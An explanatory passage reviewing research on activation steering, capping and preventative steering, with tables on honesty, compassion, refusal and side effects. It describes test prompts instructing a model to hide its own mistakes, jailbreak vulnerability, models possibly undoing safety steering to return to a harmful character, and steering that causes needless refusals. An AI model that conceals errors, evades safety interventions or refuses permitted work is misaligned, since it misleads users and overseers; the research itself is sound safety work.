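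If an activation falls below the boundary, the target method moves it to a fixed projection far inside the good range. The mirror method reflects it across the boundary, so an activation 2 units below ends up 2 units above. A coefficient can make it move further. The table compares these methods with capping, using invented projections, a boundary of 10 and a target of 13. Constant steering adds 2.2 to every projection.

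| Original projection | Constant steering | Capping | Target method | Mirror method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 | 5.6 | 10 | 13 | 16.6 |
| 7.8 | 10 | 10 | 13 | 12.2 |
| 9.9 | 12.1 | 10 | 13 | 10.1 |
| 11.4 | 13.6 | 11.4 | 11.4 | 11.4 |

An activation at 9.9 is almost acceptable already. Capping and the mirror method barely change it, while the target method moves it by 3.1.

In the honesty tests, a system prompt told the model to hide a mistake it had made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user then asked about it. In the compassion tests, the prompt told the model to be dismissive towards people with emotional problems. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 100. These are Llama's results with each method's best settings, along with its accuracy on MMLU.

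| Method | Honesty | MMLU with honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU with compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompt, no steering | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Constant steering | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target method | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror method | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

With a good system prompt and no steering, the model scored 93 for honesty and 81 for compassion. All three methods recovered much of the trait. But when steering for honesty, the target method lowered the MMLU score by 16 points, more than constant steering did. Herbster and colleagues found that Llama's activations on neutral text, such as exam questions, often fell below the honesty boundary, so the method kept correcting them even though nothing was wrong with the text. The corrections were also very large, because the best target lay 36 standard deviations above the average honest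 answer. In Qwen, the target method preserved ability.

The damage a threshold method does therefore depends on how many harmless tokens fall below the threshold and how far the method moves them. This may explain why capping did so little damage in English even with a threshold near the assistant's average. Capping probably affects many ordinary tokens, but it moves each one only as far as the threshold. This also suggests that capping would do more damage in a language whose ordinary text lies far below the threshold.

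Steering worked much better when Herbster and colleagues applied it to the prompt as well as the answer. With the target method, honesty reached 77 when they steered all tokens and 42 when they steered only the tokens the model wrote. Part of the benefit seems to come from weakening the harmful instruction as the model reads it. Lu and colleagues capped every token, so their jailbreak results may come partly from the same effect.

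Herbster and colleagues also ran longer conversations. In the compassion tests, a second copy of the model played a distressed user for ten turns and responded to the steered replies, which avoids the main weakness of a replay. All three methods kept the model compassionate. Constant steering made the text less coherent and more repetitive over the ten turns, and the mirror method caused the least repetition. The simulated user was still a language model, but the result makes it more plausible that a threshold method can work in a live conversation.

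Steering at run time can also reduce misalignment caused by fine-tuning. Herbster and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 per cent. Steering it with the honesty direction from the original model lowered the rate to 24.2 per cent with the target method and 20.8 per cent with the mirror method. The direction still worked after fine-tuning, but steering with it alone removed only about half of the misalignment.

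These methods barely slow the model. Llama took about 61 milliseconds per token with or without them, since each method needs only a dot product and a comparison at one layer. Capping 16 layers repeats a similar calculation 16 times, which is still tiny compared with the computation needed to run the model. The tests covered one conversation at a time, so the overhead might differ in a service that processes many at once.

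### Models that recover from steering

Large models may partly undo a change to their activations. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) steered five models towards irrelevant topics by boosting a single feature from a sparse autoencoder on every token while the models answered practical questions. In one example, they asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate a probability while boosting a feature for body positions. The model began to write about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability fairly well, although the steering was still on.

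Llama 3.3 70B openly restarted and improved its answer in 3.8 per cent of 4,877 steered responses. The four smaller models did so in less than 1 per cent. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 trials. Telling Llama to stop and get back on track when it went off topic raised its rate to 14.8 per cent. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed cases where a model returned to the subject without saying so.

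Llama could restart without detecting the steering. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model the beginning of an off-topic answer as if it had written it, the model restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, more often than the steered model did in a matched comparison. The steered model stayed on topic better after its own correction than after an equally long on-topic passage from an unsteered answer, with average scores of 54.5 and 30.4. The correction may provide stronger context, or it may trigger some mechanism that counteracts the steering.

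Llama 3.3 70B is also one of the two models that Lu and colleagues capped, so its ability to recover from steering could affect capping. McKenzie and colleagues note that a model cannot tell helpful steering from an attack and may resist both. But they added unrelated directions at a single layer, whereas capping raises activations along a relevant direction, at many layers, and only where they are low. A capped answer would also usually read like a normal assistant's answer, with nothing off topic to make the model start over.

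Jailbreaks are more worrying because the prompt asks for a harmful character, so a capped reply that sounds like the assistant departs from the instructions. A model could detect the mismatch and return to the harmful character. Researchers could test for this by checking whether capped models begin with a safe answer and then give a harmful one later in the same reply. McKenzie and colleagues leave recovery from safety-related steering as an open problem, and Lu and colleagues measured only the overall rate of harmful answers.

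## Checking for side effects and lost capability

Capping preserved scores on four ability benchmarks, and Kaczér and colleagues found that models trained with preventative steering still learned two harmless tasks, but neither result rules out other damage. A steered model can keep its knowledge and arithmetic while becoming easier to trick into harmful answers or starting to refuse ordinary requests. Before trusting an intervention, an operator should test at least these six things.

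| What to test | Typical measure | Problem it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Target trait | A judge's score on held-back questions | The intervention does not work |
| Coherence | A judge's score for readable, consistent text | The push is too strong |
| General ability | MMLU, school maths, instruction following | Lost knowledge or skill |
| Refusal of harmful requests | HarmBench, StrongREJECT, jailbreak prompts | Weaker safeguards |
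| Refusal of harmless requests | The harmless questions in XSTest | A model that refuses too much |
| Unrelated behaviours | Judge scores for a long list of behaviours | A change in manner that nobody wanted |

Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, call an intervention specific if it changes only the property it targets, and they distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that the model keeps its fluency and unrelated abilities. Control specificity means that it keeps closely related behaviours, so a model steered to stop refusing harmless questions should still refuse harmful ones. Robust specificity means that it also keeps those related behaviours when conditions change, such as during a jailbreak. Of the 12 earlier papers in their overview, eight tested general specificity, two tested control specificity and none tested robust specificity.

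### An audit of preventative steering

The paper that introduced preventative steering recommended it because it preserved MMLU scores, but did not test refusal. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested refusal in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*. They extracted sycophancy and hallucination vectors with the original pipeline, then fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B on data that showed one of the two traits. During training they added the matching vector at one layer, with coefficients from 0 to 3 in steps of 0.25. The run at 0 shows the effect of the data without steering.

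The team then tested each trained model on harmful requests from HarmBench, StrongREJECT and XSTest, and scored its trait expression, coherence and MMLU. Steering did no harm by the usual checks, since coherence stayed flat or rose slightly as the coefficient increased and MMLU moved by at most 2.1 points within any one series of runs. Llama's MMLU scores ranged more widely across all runs, from 58.0 to 62.9 per cent, probably because that range covers both traits. If so, the training data affected Llama's knowledge more than steering did.

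Refusal changed far more. The table gives the attack success rate on HarmBench in per cent.

| Model | Trait in the data and vector | No steering | Coefficient 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Hallucination | 61.0 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Hallucination | 72.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Hallucination | 91.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophancy | 8.2 | 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Sycophancy | 20 | 14 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | Sycophancy | 48 | 48 |

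Steering with the hallucination vector made all three models much safer by this measure, in large part because the hallucination data alone seem to have weakened refusal. Without steering, Llama complied with 61 per cent of the requests after fine-tuning on the hallucination data, compared with 8 per cent after the sycophancy data. Tang and colleagues suggest that steering mostly counteracted this effect. Training on data that always supply an answer also teaches a model not to decline, and steering with the hallucination vector may have left less of this for the model to learn.

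The vector had much less effect on hallucination, the trait it was meant to suppress. By a coefficient of 1.25, most of the change in refusal had happened, but hallucination scores were still above 96 per cent. At a coefficient of 3, they were still 70 per cent or above on every model. The researchers conclude that the vector acts more strongly on refusal than on hallucination. The comparison may slightly understate the effect on hallucination, because a model could become noticeably less prone to invention and still invent something in nearly every answer, which would keep its score near 100. Still, the result shows that preventative steering can fail to suppress the trait it targets. It brought hallucination back to the baseline in the earlier experiment with new facts, but those data encouraged the trait only indirectly, while the audit's data contained examples of it.

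Calling these models safer is also a problem. The team used only the unsafe prompts from XSTest, not the harmless ones, so none of the three benchmarks penalises needless refusal. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on all of them, as would one so wary of inventing things that it claimed not to know the answer. The team also didn't run the safety benchmarks on the models before fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether steering restored the original level of refusal, fell short of it or went past it.

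As the coefficient rose, HarmBench and StrongREJECT scores approached zero on both Qwen models. But compliance with XSTest's unsafe prompts levelled off at roughly 25 to 30 per cent on the smaller model and 37 to 43 per cent on the larger one.

Sycophancy steering produced smaller changes, and their direction varied by benchmark. On Llama, HarmBench compliance rose while XSTest compliance fell from 8.5 to about 6.5 per cent. On Qwen2.5 7B, HarmBench and StrongREJECT results improved and XSTest results got slightly worse. On the 14-billion-parameter model, HarmBench results did not change, StrongREJECT fell from 67 to 61 and XSTest compliance rose from 42 to 59. Testing this last model only on HarmBench would therefore have missed the 17-point loss of safety on XSTest.

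The increase on Llama, from 8.2 to 11.9 per cent, is the audit's main evidence that preventative steering can weaken refusal, but it is weak evidence. Tang and colleagues describe it as a relative increase of 46 per cent. All the HarmBench rates they give to one decimal place match whole numbers of answers out of 159. If that was the number of prompts, harmful answers rose from 13 to 19, a difference chance could easily produce. The reductions with the hallucination vector are much too large to be due to chance.

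Each point in the audit comes from a single training run, and the researchers give no confidence intervals, so the shape of the curves is hard to interpret. On Llama, for example, hallucination steering lowered HarmBench compliance to 14.5 per cent at a coefficient of 2.25, but beyond that compliance rose again to 22.0 per cent. The rise could come from steering too hard or from variation between runs. For the 14-billion-parameter model, the team chose the layers by scaling the smaller Qwen model's choices in proportion to depth, without testing alternatives.

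### An unequal comparison with run-time steering

Tang and colleagues also subtracted the same vectors while a model generated text. This pushed the trait below 6 per cent on every model. Coherence usually stayed above 89 per cent, but it fell to 40 per cent for Llama with the hallucination vector at the strongest setting. Preventative steering left most of the hallucination in place, but these results alone don't show that run-time steering is the better method.

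However, the two methods started from different models. The team applied run-time steering to the original chat models, whose trait scores were between 4 and 34 per cent. The models in the preventative condition were trained on data full of the trait, which raised scores to between 89 and 100 per cent when no steering was used. Lowering a score from 34 to 6 in a model that never learned the trait is much easier than undoing thorough training in it.

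The researchers steered the original models because they had extracted the vectors from those models' activations, and because doing so isolates the vector's effect from that of fine-tuning. They acknowledge that the two methods cannot be matched for trait expression. A fair comparison would subtract the vector from the model that had been fine-tuned without steering, as the experiment with new facts did. It would also run the safety benchmarks and MMLU for both methods, but the team ran them only for preventative steering. The audit therefore doesn't establish which method has worse side effects.

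### Effects on other behaviours

Safety benchmarks detect only the changes they were designed to measure. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) searched more widely. They listed 67 behaviours of an assistant, from asking clarifying questions to using analogies, and made a steering vector for each from the difference in mean activations over about 50 pairs of prompts. In Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B, between 47 and 52 of the vectors, depending on the model, reliably changed the behaviour they were made for.

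The researchers steered with each working vector at five strengths, all weak enough to keep the text fluent. They collected four answers at each strength to each of 96 prompts, which included vague requests, broken code, angry customers and borderline safety questions. A judge model, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. For each pair of behaviours, the researchers fitted a straight line to the scores. The line's slope measures how much steering towards one behaviour changes the other.

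Between 33 and 50 per cent of the pairs showed a statistically significant effect, or about 22 to 33 side effects for every behaviour steered. The typical significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points over the whole range of strengths, which is small for any one behaviour, but some effects were much larger. Steering Gemma 3 4B to explain its policies clearly when declining a request raised its initiative (volunteering suggestions) by 1.09 points. In a small control test, steering in random directions changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so general disturbance to the model doesn't explain the side effects.

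A single axis accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation in side effects, running from elaborate answers, with examples and unrequested suggestions, to terse ones. An operator can therefore check quickly for the most likely side effect by looking at whether the steered model's answers have become more elaborate or terser. Counting words is not enough, since response length alone explained at most 19 per cent of the effects. The check would also miss many effects on safety, which lay mostly outside this axis in the two Gemma models.

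These findings depend heavily on the judge. A second judge from another model family agreed closely with the first, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but agreement between two models doesn't show that people would agree with either. One of the researchers rated answers for 15 behaviours without seeing the judge's scores, and the ratings met the team's preset standard, a rank correlation of 0.70, for only four. The vectors also differ from persona vectors, because the team took activations at the last token of the prompt instead of averaging them over answers. We should expect persona vectors to have side effects too, but not necessarily as many or of the same kinds.

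### Forecasting side effects

Measuring all these effects took about 128,000 answers per model, so it would help to know in advance which ones to look for. A common shortcut is to compare the trait vectors. If the vectors for two traits have low cosine similarity, steering along one should not change the other trait.

Ong and colleagues show that cosine similarity can't predict side effects in general, because it is the same whichever of two traits is steered, while the side effects can differ. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more often, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs where both effects were significant, 18 to 26 per cent had opposite signs. Cosine similarity explained at most 19 per cent of the variation in side effects, and the best of several refined versions of the measure explained 23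 per cent.

Their own forecast takes account of what the model does with an activation after the steered layer. It has two parts, and both come from 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary answers with no steering. The first is a matrix W that estimates the activation four or five layers later from the activation at the steered layer. The second is a probe r for each behaviour, a direction in the later layer that predicts the judge's score for that behaviour. If v is the steering vector, the forecast side effect is

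M = (Wv) · r.

Take an invented example with two numbers per token. Let (1, 0) be the direction for thoroughness and (0, 1) the direction for disclosing uncertainty, and suppose the probes point the same ways. The cosine similarity is 0, so the shortcut predicts no side effects. Now suppose that W turns (1, 0) into (0.9, 0.4) and (0, 1) into (−0.3, 0.8). Steering towards thoroughness then has a forecast effect on uncertainty of

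(0.9, 0.4) · (0, 1) = 0.4,

while steering towards uncertainty has a forecast effect on thoroughness of

(−0.3, 0.8) · (1, 0) = −0.3.

The signs are opposite, as they were in Gemma.

The forecasts were useful but far from precise. For each vector the method had not seen, the researchers ranked the other behaviours by forecast effect and compared that ranking with the measured one. The average rank correlation was between 0.35 and 0.39, depending on the model, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity. Repeating the measurement would give 0.83 to 0.91, so the forecasts miss most of the predictable variation.

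Predicting whether a behaviour will become stronger or weaker is easier. Among the tenth of side effects it forecast to be largest, the method got the direction right 68 to 78 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 58 per cent for always guessing the more common direction. Its advantage over cosine similarity is less clear here, because cosine similarity was right 66 to 75 per cent of the time on its own top tenth, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance on any of the three models.

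The forecast also missed most of the largest side effects, with only 18 to 23 per cent of them in its top tenth. Knowing which behaviours change easily under any steering direction predicted the size of side effects better, but that requires measurements from earlier steering. An operator could use the forecast to decide what to test first, but skipping a test because the forecast was low would be a mistake.

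### Effects on refusal

A wrong prediction about side effects would matter most for refusal, and studies disagree about whether similarity between directions predicts changes in refusal. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, tested vectors for ordinary behaviours on six models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. They found that steering for traits with no obvious connection to safety can weaken a model's refusals, and that other traits can strengthen them. In every model except the smallest, a vector's similarity to the refusal direction predicted its effect on refusals well. Ong and colleagues found no such relationship, and their data rule out even a moderately strong one.

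Li and colleagues counted harmful answers to jailbreak prompts, while Ong and colleagues had a judge rate how strictly the model treated mostly ordinary or borderline requests. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction may predict resistance to attack without predicting strictness in ordinary use. Until someone measures both effects with the same vectors, operators shouldn't take low similarity as evidence that a vector is safe.

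Li and colleagues also tried removing the part of each vector that lay along the refusal direction. This reduced the effects on safety but did not eliminate them, which is consistent with the earlier evidence that refusal involves more than one direction. A later layer might also rebuild the removed part.

Steering can also increase refusals of harmless requests. Li and colleagues saw this with a vector that pointed partly along the refusal direction. A vector that makes a model look safer on HarmBench may therefore also make it less useful, which is another reason to want the missing half of XSTest in the audit of preventative steering.

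Goyal and Daumé examined the opposite case, steering to reduce needless refusals. They tried five methods on four models of up to 8 billion parameters. The models mostly kept their general knowledge, maths ability and fluency, and still refused most plainly harmful requests. But they became more vulnerable to jailbreaks, even when the data used to find the steering direction included examples of proper refusals. This is probably because jailbreaks disguise harmful requests, so steering a model towards answering harmless requests also affects how it responds to the disguised ones. In the one layer the researchers plotted, the disguised requests had activations close to those of harmless ones.

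This was a single task, chosen because it directly involves refusal, so the effect may be weaker for a trait such as humour. A sensible precaution is to run jailbreak tests on each persona vector, in the direction and at the strength the operator intends to use. Testing one trait's vector is poor evidence about another's, as the audit's two traits show.

### Steering against a plain prompt

Whether side effects are acceptable depends partly on the alternatives, the simplest of which is to ask for the behaviour in the prompt. In *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Each method had to make the models mention a given concept while answering unrelated questions, and most methods were tested on 500 concepts. For the main prompting baseline, another language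 model wrote a short instruction for each concept.

A judge scored from 0 to 2 how clearly each answer expressed the concept. The researchers then measured 11 possible side effects, covering fluency, relevance to the question, knowledge, language understanding, maths, instruction following, truthfulness, two kinds of social bias, harmful compliance and needless refusal. For each one they computed

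d = (unsteered score − steered score) / range of the scale,

with the sign reversed for measures where a lower score is better. The average of the 11 values is the composite side effect. If fluency fell from 1.8 to 1.5 on its scale of 0 to 2, for example, d would be 0.15. A composite of 0.12 means that the model lost, on average, 12 per cent of the range of each measure.

In both models, the activation steering methods that expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting also had larger composite side effects. A-PSR, the best-known recent method in the comparison, learns how strongly to steer each token at every layer. It raised the concept score by 1.30 points on the larger model, with a composite side effect of 0.12. An operator who needs a stronger effect than a prompt can give may still choose steering and accept the larger side effect.

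The results are less encouraging for difference of means, the method behind persona vectors. In the 2-billion-parameter model, on 50 concepts and English questions, it raised the concept score by 0.31 points and lowered fluency by 0.26, while prompting raised the concept score by 0.96 and lowered fluency by 0.01. Methods that learned their direction through training generally did better than those that only compared averages.

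The conclusion doesn't depend much on how the researchers weighted the 11 measures. They drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any method beat prompting on both counts. When every set of weights was equally likely, in more than 99.8 per cent of draws no method did. When they favoured sets that put nearly all the weight on a few measures, that share fell to 89 per cent for the smaller model and 92 per cent for the larger.

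How far this applies to character is uncertain. Making a model mention a concept unrelated to the question is an odd task that suits prompting, because chat models are trained to follow instructions. For personality traits, Feng and colleagues found that steering did slightly better than a good prompt, though they did not run a comparable range of side-effect tests. Yang and colleagues also didn't test capping or preventative steering. Capping has to work when the prompt is the problem, as in a persona jailbreak, so a fair test would compare it with a protective system prompt under the same attacks.

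### What "no capability loss" leaves out

Claims that an intervention does not reduce capability usually rest on MMLU or a few similar benchmarks, which are weak tests of longer answers. When interventions did damage in Yang and colleagues' tests, the answers often strayed from the question or read badly.

Refusal of harmless requests is the most neglected side effect. The audit of preventative steering didn't measure it, and neither did any of the four benchmarks that Lu and colleagues used to check capping. Tests for other side effects can't replace a direct test. When Yang and colleagues ranked the methods separately by each side effect, the ranking for needless refusal correlated weakly or negatively with most of the others, so a method that preserved maths and knowledge could still be among the worst for refusing too much.

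A steering vector can help with some questions and hurt with others while leaving the average score unchanged, so researchers should also count how many individual answers changed. Yang and colleagues found that weak steering sometimes improved MMLU scores, and that reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss.

Most capability tests are in English. Yang and colleagues repeated some of theirs in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish with the smaller model. Steering usually expressed the concept about as well as in English, but answers lost more relevance than in English with 11 of 13 methods and more fluency with 9. This matters particularly for capping, because its English threshold lies above Qwen's ordinary activations in 30 other languages.

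The audit's 2.1-point limit on changes in MMLU score applies to the difference between models fine-tuned with steering and models fine-tuned without it, so it does not include any capability lost through fine-tuning itself. To claim that preventative steering leaves a model as capable and as safe as it was before fine-tuning, researchers would have to compare the steered model with the original, repeat each training run several times, and add the harmless half of XSTest and a set of jailbreaks to the tests.
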